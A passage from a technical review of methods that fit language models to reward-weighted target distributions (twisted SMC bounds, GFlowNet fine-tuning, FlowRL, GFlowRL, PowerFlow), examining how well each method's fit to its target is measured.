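For an unfinished text, a twist is a learned estimate of the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's possible continuations. At the last token, the actual exp(r/β) replaces this estimate. The product of the average weights from all the steps is an estimate of Z, and its expected value is exactly Z even if the twists are poor.

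In the worked example, the ideal twist is 1.91 after an initial zero and 1.09 after an initial one. The original model generates each half the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the twists and rescaling gives an initial one 36% of the time, which matches the target. Ideal twists for every prefix would therefore make the sampler exact.

The average logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues replace one of the K texts with an exact target draw, keep it through every round of step 3, and average the logarithm of the same product. The section on importance weights explains why the two kinds of draw give bounds in opposite directions. Each run needs only one exact draw, and the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero as K grows.

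The first test used a small model that writes children's stories. The target kept only 10-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, which the original model might produce once in hundreds of thousands of attempts. The texts sampled from the original model for weighting generally included none. With learned twists, the bounds converged, and they did so with orders of magnitude fewer texts when the twists also guided the choice of each token. With this guidance, resampling in step 3 made no difference, so ordinary importance weighting worked just as well.

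They then measured how closely trained models matched three target distributions: toxic stories (20 tokens), one-star product reviews (10 tokens, from GPT-2 Medium), and the 15 missing tokens that precede a given 10-token continuation. The table compares their contrastive method for learning twists with two ways of training a model directly. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimizes KL(q||π), and DPG minimizes KL(π||q). Each cell lists KL(q||π) followed by KL(π||q), in nats.

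| | Contrastive twists | DPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.11 / 1.07 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.98 / 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.04 / 0.87 |
| Missing text | 23.9 / 8.9 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the best score in the direction it minimizes and the worst in the other. The gap between its two scores is far smaller than sampler C's (0.41 against 18.2), so it doesn't suggest that PPO lost a large mode. On the missing-text task, PPO covered the target much less well than DPG, which could train on exact draws while PPO trained only on its own.

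The measurements are fairly precise. For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 draws from each model and 2,000 from the target, which generally gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.05 to 0.10 nats. They used the same estimate of log Z for every method, so an error in it wouldn't change the rankings.

Even the best of these fits may be rough, since by Pinsker's inequality a KL of 0.47 nats guarantees only that the total variation distance (TV) is below 0.49. With exact q(x) and tight bounds on log Z, a tester could estimate TV directly from the same draws.

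### Fine-tuning with GFlowNet objectives

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet loss. In one demonstration, the prompt asks for a random integer between 0 and 100, so the target distribution is uniform. The original 6-billion-parameter model had a divergence of 3.37 nats from uniform, about as uneven as choosing equally among only three or four numbers. PPO taught it to produce valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training lowered the divergence to 0.0000975 nats.

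That figure is probably as low as the experiment could show. The plotted distributions contain 512,000 integers each. If the divergence was computed from those counts, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.0000977 on average by chance. The result is strong evidence of a good fit, but the target has only 101 objects, all equally likely.

On the harder tasks, Hu and colleagues measured usefulness:

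- For sentence continuations, they reported the highest likelihood among eight samples and how much the samples differed in meaning.
- For missing sentences in stories, they compared the output with the original sentence. The similarity score was 0.184, against 0.094 for ordinary supervised training.
- For arithmetic with three numbers, accuracy was 95.2%, against 72.1% for supervised training and 30.6% for PPO. With five numbers, more than any training problem had, it was 40.7%, against 12.8% and 5.6%.

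The arithmetic results are good evidence that the method helps models generalize. They don't show that the model produces chains of reasoning in the right proportions, because a model that always used one reliable chain could be just as accurate.

### Matching reward distributions in reasoning

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) applied the idea to long mathematical reasoning and programming. Its stated target is p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z with 1/β = 15, and a small network learns log Z for each prompt. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) replaced this network with an average over the responses already sampled for the prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters, and diversity scored from 1 to 5 by another language model.

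| | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

Neither paper reports a distance to the target on the reasoning tasks. The scores show that the new methods produce better and more varied solutions, which may be all a user wants. But nobody knows how accurate or diverse a correct sampler would be, so a higher score could mean a better fit or a worse one. Zhu and colleagues also evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded unlikely tokens, so their scores measure a different distribution from the one they trained.

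In the fourth row, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned log Z with random noise, and accuracy didn't fall. They conclude that the learned value contributes little. Theory predicts much the same result, because when a model trains on its own draws, any constant in the loss cancels out of the average gradient, apart from the effects of response length, and only adds noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether FlowRL matched its target. A more direct, synthetic test used a target with three separate modes. After 500 training steps, both versions of FlowRL produced nearly uniform samples that lacked those modes.

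*Beyond Normalization* (2026) takes a more favorable view of the learned Z, linking it to the model's current accuracy on each prompt and using it to choose training problems. The link makes sense, because the learned log Z moves towards the lower bound on log Z, as it did for sampler C. For rewards of 0 and 1, this bound is

(the current accuracy)/β − KL(q||p₀).

It can be far too low. With the same rewards, the true value is

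Z = 1 − a + a·exp(1/β),

where a is the original model's accuracy on the prompt. If a is 25% and 1/β is 15, log Z is 13.6, but the lower bound at the start of training is only 3.75. The average in GFlowRL estimates the same bound.

The losses also don't quite aim at the stated target. To stabilize training on long responses, FlowRL and GFlowRL divide the log-probabilities by the number of tokens n. FlowRL's loss is then zero when

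log(q(x)/p₀(x)) = n·(r(x)/β − log Z).

Suppose the original model solves a problem a quarter of the time, using 500 tokens in half of its correct solutions and 1,000 in the other half. The stated target keeps the two lengths equally common. With fixed rewards, a model with zero loss would write the longer solutions 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe the change as a mild approximation that vanishes if responses have similar lengths. FlowRL also rescales each reward by the mean and spread of its group of eight responses, so a response's score varies from batch to batch.

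*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the length problem. Its target is the original model's own probability raised to a power, usually 4, with no external reward. Matching this target directly made responses collapse to very short ones, which may be what the target requires. If every token is an even choice between two options, there are 2^n responses of length n, each with probability 2^−n, and their fourth powers add up to 2^−3n. Each additional token divides that total by eight, so a sampler that fit this target well would favor very short responses and be a poor model.

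They therefore also divide by length, and prove that the result is the closest distribution to the stated target with the same average length. In a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 9% of pairs of responses were in the wrong order relative to the stated target. Work in this area rarely attempts to measure fit, but this measure is weak because, like a rank correlation, it can't detect when a distribution has been raised to the wrong power. The untrained model would therefore have scored a perfect 0%.

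### Exact draws and long outputs

For some targets, rejection sampling can produce exact draws using the original model. The tester samples responses from p₀ instead of uniformly and keeps each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The share kept is Z/exp(r_max/β), or 75% in the worked example.

The other way is to choose a target that the original model can already sample. Zhao and colleagues did this for missing text. As in simulation-based calibration, they generated 25 tokens from the model and treated the last 10 as the data, which makes the first 15 an exact draw from the target. This works for text of any length. However, the model also generates the endings, so a good fit may not carry over to endings written by people, like those in Hu and colleagues' story task.

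How long rejection sampling takes depends less on the length of the text than on how strict the reward is. Zhao and colleagues needed several hours to collect 2,000 exact samples of toxic 20-token stories, and they had no exact samples when they raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power. If every sentence must satisfy a condition, and the original model's sentences do so 90% of the time, only one 100-sentence text in 38,000 passes.

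Reasoning tasks are easier in this respect, because a long response gets a single reward. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the penalty is weak, rejection sampling means keeping the correct responses. Chen and colleagues report that a math model with 7 billion parameters, sampled without changing its probabilities, was right 46.7% of the time on one benchmark and 4.2% on a harder one. An exact draw would then take about two responses on an average problem from the first and 24 on one from the second, although some problems would take far more. The same responses can be used to estimate a, and therefore Z, so the distance that these studies leave out can be measured for many of their prompts.

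Length makes the divergence over token sequences harder to interpret. A divergence of 1.1 nats over 20 tokens is 0.055 nats per token. At the same rate, a response of 8,000 tokens would diverge from the target by 440 nats, even if most of the difference were in wording. Plain importance weights would be useless at that divergence, and sequential Monte Carlo would depend on accurate twists for thousands of steps.

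Comparing answers or types of solution avoids much of this. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target gives all correct responses the same bonus, so their relative frequencies should stay as they were in the original model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a controlled environment. It measures the KL divergence between the original and trained models' distributions over correct responses and counts the correct modes found in 64 draws. With an ordinary KL penalty, that divergence should be zero at the optimum, but in practice the standard penalties either lowered accuracy or left a larger divergence than the paper's own penalty did.
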